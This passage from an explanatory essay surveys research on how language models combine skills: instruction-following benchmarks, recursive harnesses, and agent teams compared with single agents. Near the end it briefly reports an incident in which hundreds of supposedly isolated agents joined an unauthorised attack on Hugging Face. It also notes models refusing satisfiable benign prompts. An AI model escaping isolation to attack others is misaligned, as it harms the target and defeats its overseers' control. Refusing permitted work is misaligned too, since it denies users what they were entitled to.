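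It is less clear whether the two measurements together predict more than full-solution support alone. In Qu's experiment, the rewards helped only models that had some chance of completing a problem, and Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage has not yet improved on that prediction. The models that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples are particularly hard to reconcile with the theory. They almost always failed when asked to perform G alone but used it correctly in some complete solutions. By the test of G alone, they lacked a necessary skill, yet the rewards still raised their scores to between 17% and 40%.

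Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that component skills matter. Their two models began with fairly similar accuracy on paths with an unpractised relation, 24% and 18%, but reinforcement learning gave a much larger improvement to the model that had learned the skills separately. The models' initial average accuracy therefore does not explain the difference. A difference in pass@k might, because a model that practised only combined questions could produce a narrower range of answers and gain less from repeated attempts.

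The boundaries between the regimes are also not fixed. A model that fails a problem in 64 attempts might never solve it, or might solve it once in 10,000 attempts, in which case a longer training run might find the solution. The same model can therefore move from one regime to another when its developer runs more attempts. All the models in these experiments are small by current standards, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show how often the much larger training runs at leading companies find such rare solutions.

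Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning produces new combinations of skills comes from synthetic tasks, where the researchers decide what the component skills are. In ordinary work, whether a model appears to lack a skill or to have trouble combining the skills it has can depend on which skills the tester lists. Suppose a model writes poor market reports because it cannot judge which sources to trust. If the tester lists only search, arithmetic and prose, the model has every skill on the list and would be classed as composition-limited. Adding source judgment to the list would make it acquisition-limited, and the tester would then choose different training.

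## Limits on combining skills inside one model

Unlimited coordination depends on five separate conditions, and a low score on composite tasks doesn't show which of them a model has failed to meet. To write the heat pump report, a model has to:

- recognise that the task needs search, arithmetic and prose
- pass the right sales figures from the search to the calculation
- keep every requirement in play while it writes, such as the length, the units and the years to compare
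- learn and use each skill without damaging the others
- do all of this for no more than the three skills would cost separately

### Recognising which skills a task needs

Tests of skill combination often skip the first condition. Skill-Mix names the skills that a text has to show, and Yuan and colleagues' problems specify which function goes inside which. A manager who asks for a market report doesn't list the skills it requires or say how to combine them.

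Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested whether models can work out skills from examples in the prompt and combine them. They gave symbols invented meanings. An asterisk before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", so "Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash after two words meant "swap them", so "Sad Less" became "Less Sad". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". Each prompt mixed examples of the two simple tasks with a few examples of the composite task, in random order, and ended with a new composite question. The study tested 12 open models on nine such composite tasks.

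The models did better on the composite task when given more examples of it, but they usually did worse when given more examples of the simple tasks. For example, Llama-13B's average accuracy dropped by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

The wrong answers showed that this happened because the models often treated a composite question as a simple one. The more examples of opposites they saw, the more often they gave the opposites without doing the swap. They also relied mainly on the symbols to decide which examples were relevant. When the researchers put different symbols on the composite examples and questions, extra simple examples made little difference.

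Showing the intermediate step in the composite examples did not reliably fix this. Given "Grow Respect" with both symbols, one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It should then have only swapped the words, but it applied both operations again and answered "Respect Grow". Liu and colleagues therefore labelled every example with the step it illustrated and put question marks where a step was missing. With 30 examples of each simple task and two composite examples, average accuracy across the 12 models was 64% without intermediate steps, 67% with unlabelled steps and 73% with labelled steps.

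The study's formulas suggest that labels help by reducing the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose there are 100 possible operations and a task uses ten of them in order. To reach 95% confidence, a learner that treats the whole sequence as one unknown needs about 6.5 times as many examples as it would for a single operation. With labels showing which step each example belongs to, it needs only about 1.3 times as many.

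Newer models may have less trouble. Ordinary intermediate steps lowered accuracy for five models but raised it by roughly 15 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model, each with about 70 billion parameters. The study included none of the leading commercial models. Its symbols were also deliberately unfamiliar, so they gave models far fewer clues about what to do than a request for a market report would.

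### Passing one result to the next

A model that has recognised the right skills still has to use the result of one as the input to another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved that a single transformer layer cannot always do this. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from the other positions through several "heads", each of which computes a weighted sum of what those positions contain.

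Suppose a prompt lists people's mothers ("John's mother is Helen") and then people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother. The proof replaces the layer with three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other.

Grace's message is easy, because she can look up John and send "Helen". Faye doesn't know that the question depends on Helen, so her message has to cover everyone on her list. If the list has n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ ways to fill it in, and it takes n log₂ n bits to say which one is correct. The layer can carry only H(d + 1)p bits from Faye's part of the prompt, where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head produces and p is the number of bits per number. If

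n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

then at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is right. A layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry 12,480 bits, which is too few for a list of more than about 1,200 people. With 2,000 people and randomly filled lists, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 14% of questions wrong.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for models with more than one layer, and real models have many. Once the first layer has found Helen's name, the second can look up her profession. The same argument also shows that one layer can't answer some questions that need only one look-up, so it is about how little information one layer can carry. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a similar one-layer limit for state-space models, an alternative to transformers. *Theoretical limitations of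 multi-layer Transformer* (2024) studies longer chains of functions in deeper models, but its construction uses lists too long to fit in a prompt, with more than 10⁴² entries for a two-layer model with the dimensions above.

The model can also write down its intermediate results, a method called chain of thought. If it writes "John's mother is Helen", it only has to look up Helen's profession next. This makes the output longer. For long chains of functions, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)), so a list 100 times as long can require ten times as many steps.

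A separate argument applies to models with any fixed number of layers that answer without writing out steps. The working memory such a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. If a widely accepted but unproved conjecture is true, some tasks need more memory than that, such as determining whether any series of permitted moves leads from a starting point to a goal. The limit applies only to sufficiently large problems, and the proof doesn't establish how large.

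When Peng and colleagues wrote, the best-known experimental evidence was *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023). It tested transformers on multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles and choosing numbers from a list to maximise their sum, and found that performance fell rapidly as problems needed more steps. Those results describe models from 2023. In a benchmark from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), 15 more recent models met a logic-grid requirement 85% of the time when it was the only requirement. This is a rough comparison, and it doesn't show how quickly their accuracy would fall on deeper puzzles.

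A model can use a result it has written down only if it can find it again. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) hid facts about invented places and creatures in texts of up to 512,000 tokens. All five models tested answered at least 98% of simple factual questions correctly in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 67% to 87% correctly, depending on how the text was formatted, and many of its failures were refusals to answer. Each question needed only one fact, so a long task that needs several would have more chances to fail.

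### How many requirements a model can hold at once

Researchers usually test capacity by giving a model more and more instructions to follow in one response. Following an instruction usually draws on a small skill, such as counting sentences or avoiding a letter, although an instruction is not quite a component skill.

Vasileva used 36 kinds of instruction and gave each model between 1 and 12 at a time. A prompt might ask for a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight characters. A program checked every instruction, so the results did not depend on another model's judgment. The average share of instructions that the models followed fell gradually:

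share followed = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Here k is the number of instructions. The formula, fitted to prompts with up to 8 instructions, predicted the results for 9 to 12 instructions with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of responses that followed every instruction fell much faster. The table gives the values from Vasileva's fitted curves and, for comparison, the result of applying the AND rule to the average.

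| Instructions | Followed, on average | All followed | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 | 56% | 23% | 10% |
| 8 | 41% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 12 | 29% | 1% | under 0.001% |

The models did better than the AND rule predicts, largely because the averages combine strong and weak models. If half of the models follow each instruction 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the average is 50%, and the rule predicts that the models will follow all four instructions 6% of the time. The actual average is 21%, almost all of it from the stronger half. A forecast that multiplies average success rates can therefore badly underestimate the best models.

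Even the best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% complete success at seven instructions. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer.

Other tests give different limits. Eliav asked for essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules concerned structure, such as the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If the model's success on each rule were independent of the others, 94% with 10 rules would imply 99.4% reliability per rule and 77% with 40 rules. The actual rate with 40 was less than a third of that, even though the larger sets had a higher proportion of simple word rules. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

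Models follow the most instructions at once in tests that only require them to include keywords. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words, and the best model included 68% of them when given all 500. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. These models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists much longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Missing 1% of 5,000 words still means missing 50, so a test that required every word would give a much lower limit.

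GPT-5.5 could therefore handle thousands of keywords but usually failed to follow seven of Vasileva's instructions at once. This is probably because a required word only has to appear once, while a limit on word length applies to every word in the response. In Vasileva's results, responses scored about 97% for partial compliance with word-length limits but fully complied only 47% of the time. Accuracy also fell twice as fast for instructions about structure, such as the number of sentences, as for those about vocabulary. Vasileva compares the limit of five or six instructions to the limits of human working memory, but the keyword results make a fixed number of slots unlikely.

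Measured performance also depends on the grader. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten compatible instructions for the same writing task and compared a rule-based program with GPT-4o as the grader. With five instructions, 57% of responses followed all of them according to the program, and 82% according to GPT-4o. With more instructions, the figures were 21% and 66%. Skill-Mix used GPT-4 as its grader, so its scores for large combinations may have been inflated in the same way, although its questions were different.

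Real instructions can be long enough for these limits to matter. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected AI agent instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. Models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly, and the paper recommends splitting such tasks into parts with shorter instructions.

Vasileva's test also shows that many combinations are impossible. Before using a set of instructions, a program checked whether any text could satisfy all of them. It rejected about 32% of random sets of four and 98% of sets of 12, leaving only about 24 million of the 1.25 billion ways to choose 12 instructions from 36. Component skills in general may conflict less often than writing instructions do, but a count of 2ⁿ − 1 sets of skills includes any that cannot be combined.

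### Whether one skill damages another

Learning can damage a small model's existing skills through forgetting or negative transfer (when practice at one task makes a model worse at another). This happened in Sun and colleagues' matrix problems and Okawa and colleagues' image generator. These experiments do not establish how much large models lose when they train on many tasks at once.

Examples in a prompt can also interfere with one another, even though they don't change the model. Liu and colleagues found that adding examples of simple tasks made models worse at composite tasks, and vice versa.

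Vasileva tested whether instructions interfere within a response by measuring how success at one instruction correlates with success at another. The correlation, φ, is 0 if the two results are independent and positive if the instructions tend to succeed or fail together. If two skills competed, φ should be negative, because success at one would tend to come with failure at the other. The average over 601 pairs was +0.067, and only one pair was negative, at −0.055.

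The highest φ values came from pairs that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences can violate both a required sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. The φ for this pair was about 0.5. Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate almost independently and that interference does not cause the collapse.

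The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that particular pairs of instructions rarely compete. The calculation compared only prompts with the same number of instructions, so it could not detect added difficulty that affects all instructions equally. Such an effect seems to exist, because models followed 72% of instructions when given one but only 41% when given eight. Some failures were also clearly not independent, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the prompts that were possible to satisfy but that they failed, and a refusal breaks nearly every instruction at once.

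Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, give more weight to conflict between instructions. They find that it increases with the number of instructions and helps to explain the decline in performance. This is compatible with Vasileva's results, because her program removed sets that were impossible to satisfy but not sets whose instructions made each other harder to follow. For example, a 50-word essay can contain a table and three paragraphs, but they leave little room for anything else.

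Adding requirements sometimes does not noticeably harm the main skill. Harada and colleagues asked models to solve short programming problems while following up to six style rules. As the number of rules increased, the models became less likely to follow all of them, but the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable. The rules mostly concerned comments, line length and variable names, which have little effect on whether a program works.

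### What a combination costs

A model can sometimes combine skills but need much more computation than the separate skills take. Vasileva first limited Claude 4.7 Opus to 4,096 tokens per answer, including any reasoning. Raising the limit to 16,384 moved the model from tenth place to second. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% at five instructions instead of three. Part of the apparent limit on capacity therefore comes from the limit on how much a model can write.

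But more space does not always help. In Arize's test, when Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than 5,000 keywords to include, it sometimes used its whole allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

When Vasileva gave GPT-5.2 five attempts at each prompt, its success rate rose by at most 22 percentage points. The predicted rise was 53 points if the attempts were independent, but the model tended to fail on the same prompts every time. She reports that asking a model to check and revise its own answer raises its limit by one or two instructions, but asking it to plan first makes no consistent difference. Elder and colleagues report gains of up to 7 percentage points for two instructions and 4 for ten from improving responses after the model had written them.

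Extra computation therefore adds some capacity, but the gains so far are small. In all of these tests, a program could also check the result with almost no effort. For a market report, someone would have to check each attempt, which may take more work than writing it.

### Is managing a project one more skill?

A large project may need skills that none of its parts require. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* draws this argument from its author's experience with two software projects. One was Writely, which later became Google Docs. Three people built an early version in about four months, or one person-year of work. They fixed problems as they came up and could keep the whole system in their heads.

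The second project, Scalyr, analysed data from large web applications and took about 100 person-years. Fixing faults one at a time would no longer have worked, so the engineers had to study many fault reports and find a single change that would prevent a whole category. Halfway through, the largest customer left, and the company spent months choosing a new direction and then several years carrying it out. The author believes he could not have done this when he worked on Writely, and that some habits that worked there would have been harmful at Scalyr.

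According to the post, large projects need three abilities that are weak in current models: picking out relevant details from a large amount of information, continuing to learn about the project, and noticing which methods work. It also argues that tasks do not separate cleanly. An engineer who finishes one part understands the whole project slightly better, and many such small lessons can change the overall plan, but a system that discards its memory after each task loses them.

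The post responds to the view that a system only needs to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, and can then apply them repeatedly to projects of any size. On that view, coordination is one more skill to learn, and learning it would make many new combinations possible. Zhao et al. and Yuan et al. found transfer between different sets of skills, which gives this view some support.

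However, accuracy in both studies fell as combinations grew beyond the size the models had practised. If the post is right, projects are similar, and each large increase in size requires coordination skills that can't be learned from smaller projects. Coordination would then be a series of skills, and growth by recombination would pause each time until a model learned the next one.

Two projects cannot show that this is generally true. The author had more experience by the time he worked on Scalyr, which was a different kind of product as well as a larger one. One reader objected that AI research projects typically last three or four months and are easier to divide into parts than large software systems. A better test would be to train a model to manage projects of one size and then give it larger ones that need no new technical knowledge. If the model managed both equally well, that would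 suggest coordination is a single skill.

### Why separate scores do not predict a combined result

If a model scores 90% on a search benchmark and 95% on an arithmetic benchmark, we cannot simply multiply the scores to predict that it will find and calculate a growth rate correctly 86% of the time. As Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, sound evidence for each of two claims may not support the conclusion that someone draws by joining them.

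Sometimes the two results leave out a step that the combined system depends on. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that finds its own documents. Neither result measures how often the product misses an important case. If it misses one in 20% of drafts, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will be defective even though both figures are correct.

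Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for two of these tools.

Two results can also fail to combine when they measure exactly the same thing. If B is a system's benchmark score, D is whether its draft has a defect and Z is whether the final version has one, the correct calculation is

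P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

where the sum covers both possible values of D. The first term depends on B as well as D, because systems with different scores may make different kinds of mistake. A study that reports only how well reviewers catch defects on average leaves this out.

For example, suppose that system A has a higher benchmark score than system B and makes 10 defects in 100 drafts, while B makes 30. Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts one remaining defect for A and three for B. But A's defects might be harder to notice. If the reviewers caught all 30 of B's and only 6 of A's, A's final drafts would have four defects and B's would have none, despite A's higher benchmark score.

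Models can change rank when a test combines requirements. In Vasileva's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second when it had one instruction to follow, but eleventh for the share of instructions it followed across all prompts. It ranked third for the share of responses that followed every instruction, so the ranking on combined tasks also depends on how responses are scored.

A tester can avoid the problem by measuring the whole task directly, such as by checking a sample of finished market reports. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the new evidence takes the place of the benchmark scores. This evidence can justify using a model for those reports, but it cannot show how the same skills would work together in a different task.

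## Combining skills across tools, copies and agents

A harness can ease the limits on a single model by dividing a task into parts. Each call to a model starts with a fresh context, so the model sees only the text for its own part. The parts may go to copies of one model, to different models, or to ordinary programs such as a calculator.

Suppose the manager who wanted the heat pump report also has 3,000 customer comments and asks which complaint is most common in each region. A single model would have to read all of them, judge each one and keep a running count for every region. With a harness, the work could go like this:

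1. The harness saves the comments in a file and tells the model how many there are and what the first few look like.
2. The model writes a short program that divides them into 60 batches of 50.
3. For each batch, the program calls a fresh copy of the model, which labels every comment with a region and a complaint.
4. The program counts the labels, which takes no language model at all.
5. The model reads the table of counts and writes the answer.

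No copy handles more than 50 comments, and the counting is exact. But the copies cannot see each other's labels. If one writes "noise" and another writes "too loud", the program will count two different complaints. To prevent this, the model that writes the program has to give every copy the same list of labels in advance.

### Recursive language models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a general-purpose harness of this kind. It stores the whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect the prompt, and that code can call a model on any slice of it, as many times as a loop requires. The results stay in variables, and the main model receives only the beginning of what the code prints. The code can also assemble the answer from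 pieces, so the answer can be longer than the model could write in one go.

A copy can also receive its own environment and make further calls, which makes the method recursive. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack of frames. Each call adds a frame with a fresh context. When the call ends, its frame disappears and only the answer returns to the caller.

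Zhang and colleagues tested the harness with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. The table shows three of their tests. Scores in the last column are F1, which penalises both missing and wrong items.

| Method | Answering from 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Finding pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 44% | 0.1% |
| Summarising whenever the context fills up | 71% | 46% | 0.1% |
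| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the prompt in a file | 94% | 52% | 5% |
| Recursive harness, no further model calls | 88% | 36% | 44% |
| Recursive harness, one level of calls | 91% | 56% | 58% |
| Recursive harness, up to three levels | 92% | 58% | 76% |

The 1,000 documents came to at least 6 million tokens and GPT-5 can take in only 272,000, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its skills. Keeping the text outside the model solved most of that problem, and the ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the recursive harness. The extra calls mattered more when nearly every entry needed a judgment. The pairs test is the most striking because GPT-5 failed almost completely even though the prompts, at about 32,000 tokens, fit well within its limit. That test had only 20 questions, so the differences between levels are rough estimates.

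On the pairs test, one level of calls cost an average of $0.33 per question, against $0.16 for GPT-5 alone. Across the tests, the typical run with the harness was cheaper than one without it, but a few runs where the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

### The mismanaged geniuses hypothesis

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* that leading models already have most of the skills they need for far longer tasks, and that people get too little from them because they use individual calls badly. They expect the next large advance to come from models that can divide up work and manage copies of themselves. If they are right, much of the coming growth in task generality would come from recombining skills that models already have.

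They reason that a task can be unfamiliar as a whole even though a model has seen plenty of tasks like each of its parts. Dividing the task also has to be familiar. Developers therefore have to decide what kinds of division the harness allows and train models to choose good divisions. The harness matters because a model that writes out each request individually can make only a few, whereas a loop can make thousands.

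One experiment tested a small, 4-billion-parameter model on finding and reproducing particular passages in a million-token text. In the recursive harness, the model solved almost none of the problems. After reinforcement learning on a much easier version, with 32,000 tokens and one target passage instead of eight, it solved all of them. But one short program can do this search in a text of any length, so the model may have needed to learn only that program. A task that requires judgment at every step would be a harder test.

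In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on a benchmark whose problems consist of linked smaller problems. They compared the model alone, the model in the recursive harness, and the model in the same harness with hints on how to divide the problems.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With the harness | With the harness and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
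| Mathematics | 26% | 6% | 32% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |
| Overall | 39% | 51% | 66% |

At first, the harness made GPT-5.2 much worse at mathematics and computer science. In the records, GPT-5.2 often tried to solve a part by brute force until the program crashed. When it did hand parts to copies, it rarely checked their answers. Zhang and Khattab had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read these records and write the hints. Similar hints didn't help GPT-5.2 without the harness, so the hints alone don't explain the improvement.

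About four-fifths of the overall gain came from logic and chess, where a program can search for the solution. Mathematics and computer science gained about six points each. The hints came from failures on the same benchmark, so 66% is probably too optimistic for new kinds of problems. The result partly supports the hypothesis. GPT-5.2 could do more than its first score suggested, but it did not find the right division without help.

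### Training a model to manage its own calls

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether training can supply that help. They trained models on short versions of six kinds of task, then tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but did poorly on the long ones. With the recursive harness, it learned more slowly, but its scores on the long tasks stayed close to its scores on the short ones. A harness that could run code but not call the model again also handled long tasks when a program could do the work, but it did worse on tasks such as labelling questions by meaning.

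Some of the training also carried over to new subjects. For example, a model that practised finding texts with a similar writing style got better at finding mathematics problems that resembled each other. The same way of dividing the work suited both tasks.

The results were weaker on eight harder benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 alone and 46.1 in the recursive harness, and reinforcement learning on the short tasks raised the harness average only to 48.5. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate data from each benchmark, work out a good way to divide that type of task, and create artificial practice problems to match. After training on worked solutions to these problems, the model averaged 58.5 and used about half as many tokens. It had learned to carry out divisions that Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, chose for those benchmarks. This is useful, but it doesn't show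 that Qwen3.8-27B could find a good way to divide the tasks in another benchmark.

The most direct test of combination used 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time. The researchers linked these tasks in chains of four, so that the model had to solve each one to unlock the next. Under the AND rule, the model should finish 90% of the chains, but it finished 55%, with two attempts allowed at each task. By default, it worked through all four tasks in one growing context, where material left over from earlier tasks could interfere with later ones.

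Zhang and colleagues then trained it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Telling it to do so without this training had lowered the figure to 47%. The same training hurt the original Qwen model, which was much less reliable on the individual tasks. Its share of chains solved fell from 19% to 10%. Fresh contexts recovered much of the performance lost on the longer task, but only for a model that could already do the individual tasks.

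### General ability from a network of specialists

One developer controls the whole system in these experiments. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen when agents (models that use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal) from many developers work together. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself.

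A group of AI agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. In one example, agent A asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary.

To combine their skills, agents have to find each other and exchange requests in a form that both can use. The Model Context Protocol is an existing standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent is one for connecting agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills. If 20 agents each need a custom connection to 20 tools, developers have to build 400 connections. If they share a protocol, each agent and tool has to support it only once, which takes 40 implementations. But a protocol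 only carries the request, so an agent still has to choose the right partner and notice when the reply is wrong.

The network could become general gradually, as agents add skills, or quickly, if somebody introduces a much better program for assigning work. Tomašev and colleagues propose calling it general if groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough domains. A network that hires people for narrow jobs would still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. The paper presents this as a scenario and does not test it.

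Eric Drexler described a similar future in 2019, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. In his picture, very advanced abilities come from many services that each do a bounded task, and the collection as a whole has general ability. On a common reading, developers would build these services one by one, starting with the cheapest.

The main reply is that developers no longer have to build a new system for each task, because they can adapt one general model to almost any task. Suppose each new system costs $100 million. Fifty tasks then cost $5 billion, and the fifty-first costs another $100 million. If a general model costs $1 billion and each adaptation costs $1 million, the same fifty tasks cost $1.05 billion and the next costs $1 million. Most of the expense comes before the first task, and the range of tasks can grow quickly after that.

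This reply weakens the idea of separate development more than the idea of a network. A general model costs more to run than a small specialised one, so using specialists for common jobs can still make sense. Tomašev and colleagues also rely on this saving. The two views are compatible if most specialists are adapted versions of a few general models. But specialists adapted from the same model are likely to share some of its weaknesses, so adding more of them may fill fewer gaps than expected.

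### A threshold for coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a model of how much a group gains from its size. They separate competence, which is how well agents do the work itself, from coordination, which is how well they work with others. In their illustrative example, a team of m agents produces

output per agent = L · e^(1.75m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(y−1)

Here L is the team's competence and y is its average coordination. The exponential term represents the benefit of dividing work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term combines what agents gain from their colleagues' work with the attention they lose dealing with those colleagues. When y is below 1, this term shrinks as the team grows.

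Output per agent peaks where the two effects balance, at

best size = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. More competent agents produce more at every team size, but only better coordination makes a larger team worthwhile. The table applies the formulas to agents with a competence of 1.

| Coordination (y) | Best team size | Output per agent at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
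| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 5.8 |
| above 1 | no limit | grows without limit |

Suppose coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers score 1 at coding and 9 at writing, and all have a coordination of 0.75. Competence is the harmonic mean of the team's average scores, so a weak skill holds the team back. A team of six coders has a competence of 1.8 and produces 5.0 units per person. A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 in both skills, which gives it a competence of 5 and an output of 13.8 units per person. Output nearly triples even though each person's skills are unchanged. Twelve specialists do best as two teams of six, which produce 165 units in total, compared with 159 for a single team of twelve.

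A coordinator who scores only 1 at both skills but 0.97 at coordination would produce 2.3 units working alone. As the seventh member of a mixed team, she would add about 8 units, raising its output from about 83 to 91. By the same formula, a seventh specialist would add about 12, so at this size the coordinator is worth hiring mainly because specialists are in short supply.

When the coordination parameter y is above 1, a larger team always produces more per agent. Imas and colleagues suggest that AI might cross this threshold because copies of one model share the same knowledge and can pass on their complete working state. In their model, crossing it leads to a single giant firm in any market large enough to buy its output. Just above the threshold, however, output per agent grows slowly with team size. At y = 1.1, making an already large team ten times larger raises output per agent by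 only about 26%.

They admit that the specific formula is somewhat ad hoc, and their scenarios are not forecasts. Nobody has measured y for AI agents, but the evidence they cite suggests that it is currently low. For example, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by leading models to coordination between agents.

They also cite an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They present it as a failure of control. It also suggests that agents can sometimes organise in large numbers, though here not for their assigned task.

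### Teams compared with one agent

Many claims about the benefits of agent teams rest on unfair comparisons. Five agents who debate for two rounds make ten calls, compared with one for a single model that answers once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows that the difference in tokens is even larger, because each agent also has to read the others' messages in the second round. If an answer is as long as the prompt, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

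In one study that he reanalyses, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers, with no discussion, 74.7%. The debate's gain over a single answer may therefore not have come from discussion. Across the nine studies in his audit, 123 comparisons favoured the team over a single answer and also tested it against repeated answers. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared in that second test.

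In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of multi-agent team the same number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% across the models and datasets, and the best kind of team averaged 38%. With only 100 tokens, the best team led by 37% to 29%, but Tran and Kiela say this is too few for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single agent was the best system or statistically level with it.

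They explain this with a result from information theory. A message that an agent writes from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text does, so an ideal reader of the full text does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But a real model can miss much of a long or cluttered text, and a team that filters the text first can then do better.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering nine models, six kinds of work and four kinds of team. Teams and single agents were given the same total number of steps. The changes in the table are relative, so +81% in finance means a rise from 35% to 63% of tasks.

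| Work | Change with a team, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The finance tasks divided well because agents could look into regulations, news and company accounts at the same time. A single agent had to look into them one after another and ran out of steps. Dividing the Minecraft tasks did not help. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although all of them could already see the inventory, and the team used its limited steps on messages.

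Kim and colleagues also report that teams of agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This may be a real limit, since a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement. But with only six kinds of work, it is hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from the effect of tasks that are hard to divide. The software and command-line results are less certain because each system attempted only 20 tasks.

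They report that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator, and Imas and colleagues repeat the first number. The 17.2 figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how much more often teams fail. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

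These findings are compatible with the gains from recursive language models. Agents in a debate usually receive the same question and evidence, so their messages add no new information, whereas the copies in a recursive harness each read a different part of the text and the finance agents each searched a different source. Different evidence does not guarantee success, however. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a problem among agents and let them debate, the agents did worse than random guessing.

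### What a harness removes and what it moves

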